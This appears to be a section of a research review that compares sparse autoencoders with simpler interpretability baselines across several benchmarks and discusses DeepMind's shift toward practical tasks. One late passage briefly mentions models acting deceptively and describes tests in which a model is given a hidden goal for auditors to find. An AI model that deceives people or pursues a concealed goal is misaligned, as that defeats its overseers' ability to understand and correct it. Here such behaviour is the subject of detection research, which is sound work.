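Two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka led, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, turned out to be unreliable. The first builds on SHIFT and checks whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an unwanted cue such as gender. The second checks whether deleting the latents for one concept damages only the classifier for that concept.

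Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, later found that when the test deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as autoencoders trained, which, taken literally, would mean that training makes them worse. Chanin also built artificial activations from known features and tested a dictionary containing exactly those features. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than this perfect dictionary. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

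That leaves absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. The absorption result is good evidence that a new design reduced a known fault, and Karvonen and colleagues describe the margin as 30% to 40%. The RAVEL result is also fairly solid, because repeating the test on the same autoencoder changes its score very little. The probing result is weaker because all the designs scored within a narrow range, and Chanin calculates that two single-latent scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable.

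A newer version of the probing test uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of five, which lowers that threshold to 0.004. Chanin considers this version the most reliable metric in the audit. Kantamneni and colleagues had already used their datasets to compare designs by date. They took SAEBench's autoencoders with about 16,000 latents and trained probes on 16 latents from each, counting the original and updated ReLU versions separately. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the improvement was much smaller than the variation in scores.

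This comparison could easily miss a modest improvement, because with only eight designs, the correlation between date and score has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. It does make a large improvement unlikely, at least for probing and for designs published between October 2023 and December 2024.

Scores from later work are similar. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin measured a 2024 Gemma Scope autoencoder at 0.706 on RAVEL and, using a single latent, 0.763 on the 113 datasets. One of the autoencoders in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, from October 2026, scored 0.717 and 0.765, but the differences are within the noise. The later autoencoder trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as SAEBench's autoencoders, so it isn't the best that anyone could build in 2026. But supervised methods reached 0.87 on RAVEL in SAEBench,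 well above both autoencoders.

Smaller improvements may be impossible to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random seeds, and tested them with 34 metrics. Only seven metrics separated the variants better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the other metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. Researchers usually improve autoencoders through small changes like these, so a team that tests each variant once could adopt a change that doesn't help or discard one that does.

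### Newer dictionaries

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, announced on December 19, 2025, removes two disadvantages SAEs had in earlier tests. Its autoencoders use a version of the Matryoshka training loss. Those for chat models were also trained further on real user prompts and the models' own answers, whereas AxBench had to use the base model's autoencoders for its smaller chat model. The suite covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

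The technical paper doesn't compare these autoencoders with probes, prompting or steering vectors. It reports reconstruction, sparsity and automatic explanation scores, proxies that SAEBench found don't reliably predict practical performance. It lists as an open problem whether researchers can find tasks that allow a comparison with simple baselines, and how well SAEs would do on them.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses the new suite to study whether latents' labels remain accurate across languages, scripts and rewordings. Its main model is Gemma-3-27B, so tests on larger models are feasible. Rerunning AxBench or the 113-dataset study with the new autoencoders would reveal more about progress, because the results could be compared directly with the older scores.

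### How independent the negative results are

AxBench, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), the 113-dataset study and DeepMind's test on harmful requests all used Gemma-2 models with Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A defect in Gemma Scope could have lowered the SAE scores in all four, so the four results are not independent evidence against SAEs.

Such a defect is unlikely to be the main cause, because results on other models were similar. SAE latents had no clear advantage over neurons on Llama or GPT-2 either, and SAE probes brought no average gain with Llama Scope. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another example, CLaS-Bench, which tests how well methods make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the latents may not account for the whole gap.

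There is less evidence against autoencoders trained for a particular task. Goodfire trained its own autoencoder for the Rakuten project, and Anthropic's classifier for biological weapons questions used one trained mostly on biology. Makelov and colleagues trained theirs on sentences from the task itself, and their newer designs nearly matched a labelled dictionary. These are some of the best results for SAEs, and none used a general public suite. In DeepMind's experiment, however, extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap, so specialised training may help but not be enough.

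Atticus Geiger and Jing Huang both co-wrote RAVEL, AxBench and MIB, and Geiger also helped invent distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS had the best results on RAVEL and the best among MIB's original methods for finding variables. Both benchmarks score the kind of swap that DAS trains on. This weakens the claim that DAS is the best method in general, because people who think swaps are the right test chose both the method and the score.

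It weakens the comparison between neurons and latents much less. MIB selected both with the same kind of mask, and Geiger and Huang had no obvious reason to favour neurons. AxBench did not produce a win for its own method, ReFT-r1, which only tied with difference-in-means on detection and lost to prompting on steering. Dana Arad and Aaron Mueller, who co-wrote MIB, also co-wrote *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, which reported some of the better steering results for latents.

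The 113-dataset study and DeepMind's experiment are only partly independent tests. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both, and both relied mainly on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and tested the idea that a classifier with a few latents should generalise better. If the layer was a bad choice or the idea was wrong, both results would be weaker.

But if the two authors were biased, they probably favoured SAEs. Both had worked on Gemma Scope, and Rajamanoharan developed the JumpReLU design it uses. They had good reasons to want their autoencoders to win, but reported that the autoencoders did not. Deliberate or careless unfairness to SAEs is therefore less likely than in a study by people who had developed a rival method.

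### DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, in the same post that reported the experiment on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team would do less fundamental research on SAEs. They wrote that their probing results alone would not have been enough to change their plans, but other groups had also found negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (making a model forget dangerous knowledge), and the few clear wins over baselines were mostly on narrow tasks. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find cases where SAEs outperform baselines.

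They still expected SAEs to help with exploring strange model behaviour, and saw Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging sign. They said they might return to SAE research if they found an important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on the core problems. They advised other researchers to spend less effort on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and more on finding out what limits SAEs on real tasks.

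In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team applied the lesson to the whole field. It wrote that it had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and would have progressed much faster if it had measured results on practical tasks. Better designs had reduced the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how a given error related to an autoencoder's usefulness. The team now wants each project to include a "proxy task", a measurable test on a current model that stands in for a problem with future models. It recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, probing and steering, and developing new ones only when those fail.

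The Google DeepMind team still calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, and it released Gemma Scope 2 the same month. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says fundamental research on such tools remains a low priority for the team, but it hopes others will find them useful. The technical paper favours using SAEs to debug odd behaviour and trace circuits over inventing new designs.

The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that the field should judge explanations partly by what they enable people to do. In the introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, because there is no visible path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

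### The case for continuing

The critics with the strongest objections accept most of the test results but dispute what follows from them. Marks argues that when a method that involves no interpretability beats an SAE, the result counts against interpretability in general, because it suggests that the task didn't need any. In Marks's view, the result is little evidence about whether SAEs are worse than other ways of understanding a model. Marks counts a linear probe as a non-interpretability method if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction.

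This seems right about the 113-dataset study and the harmful-request experiment, whose main tests used probes only to classify. But it doesn't cover cases where SAEs lost to other tools that also work on a model's internals, such as neurons and DAS in MIB or difference-in-means steering in AxBench. Those results do count against SAEs specifically.

Marks also thinks people expected too much of SAEs. Some researchers hoped SAEs would produce a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, and Marks agrees that they should now be much less optimistic. Marks had always treated SAEs as a fancy form of clustering with a loose link to the model's mechanisms, and argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. DeepMind's position is close to this, and the two differ mainly on which tasks they expect such interpretability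 to help with.

A more fundamental objection is that short-term tasks are the wrong guide for basic research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can predict the practical effects of the most important breakthroughs, and imagines Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of their theories before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later forum post, argues that a field can't pursue both understanding and task scores because researchers end up prioritizing the scores. One of its examples is methods that describe activations in words. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation produced the description, and the description may be invented.

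People could check Newton's theory against the motions of the planets long before it had many practical uses, which weakens the Newton example. DeepMind's definition of a task allows for this kind of check. The task can be a falsifiable prediction about a model, such as which small change to a prompt will stop it from acting deceptively. Researchers can also give a model a hidden goal and test whether people who don't know the goal can find it. A method whose explanations are made up should do badly on both tests.

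A more serious worry is that researchers will pursue better scores for their own sake, as happened in SAE research. For about two years, researchers reduced reconstruction error because it was easy to measure. The same could happen with practical tasks if everyone optimised for the same few. DeepMind acknowledges this risk and advises teams to keep checking whether success on the task would still mean progress on the real problem.

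Part of the disagreement is also about how soon the work needs to be useful. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five because very capable AI might arrive soon. Someone who expects to have several decades could accept every one of these benchmark results and still reasonably spend that time on a more complete theory of how models work.

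### From 9 billion parameters to frontier models

The largest model in the main comparisons of SAEs with simple baselines is Gemma-2-9B, which dates from 2024 and has about 9 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 19 times as many. A few other studies used larger models, testing supervised steering on Gemma-3-27B and searching for patterns in datasets with an autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of these methods need access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't run them on closed frontier models.

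The gap involves task length as well as size. RAVEL and MIB use short prompts and mostly check the next few words. DeepMind writes that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which often involves large models, complex environments, long chains of reasoning and many actions in a row. None of the benchmarks in this comparison tests a model as it works through a long task.

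The rankings may not carry over to larger models. On AxBench, prompting's lead over SAEs was much larger on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 2-billion one. Matryoshka's lead on some tests appeared only on the larger of SAEBench's two models. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, which is direct evidence from a frontier model, a simple steering vector did at least as well as SAEs. This agrees with the small-model results, but it covers only one behaviour in one model from 2025.
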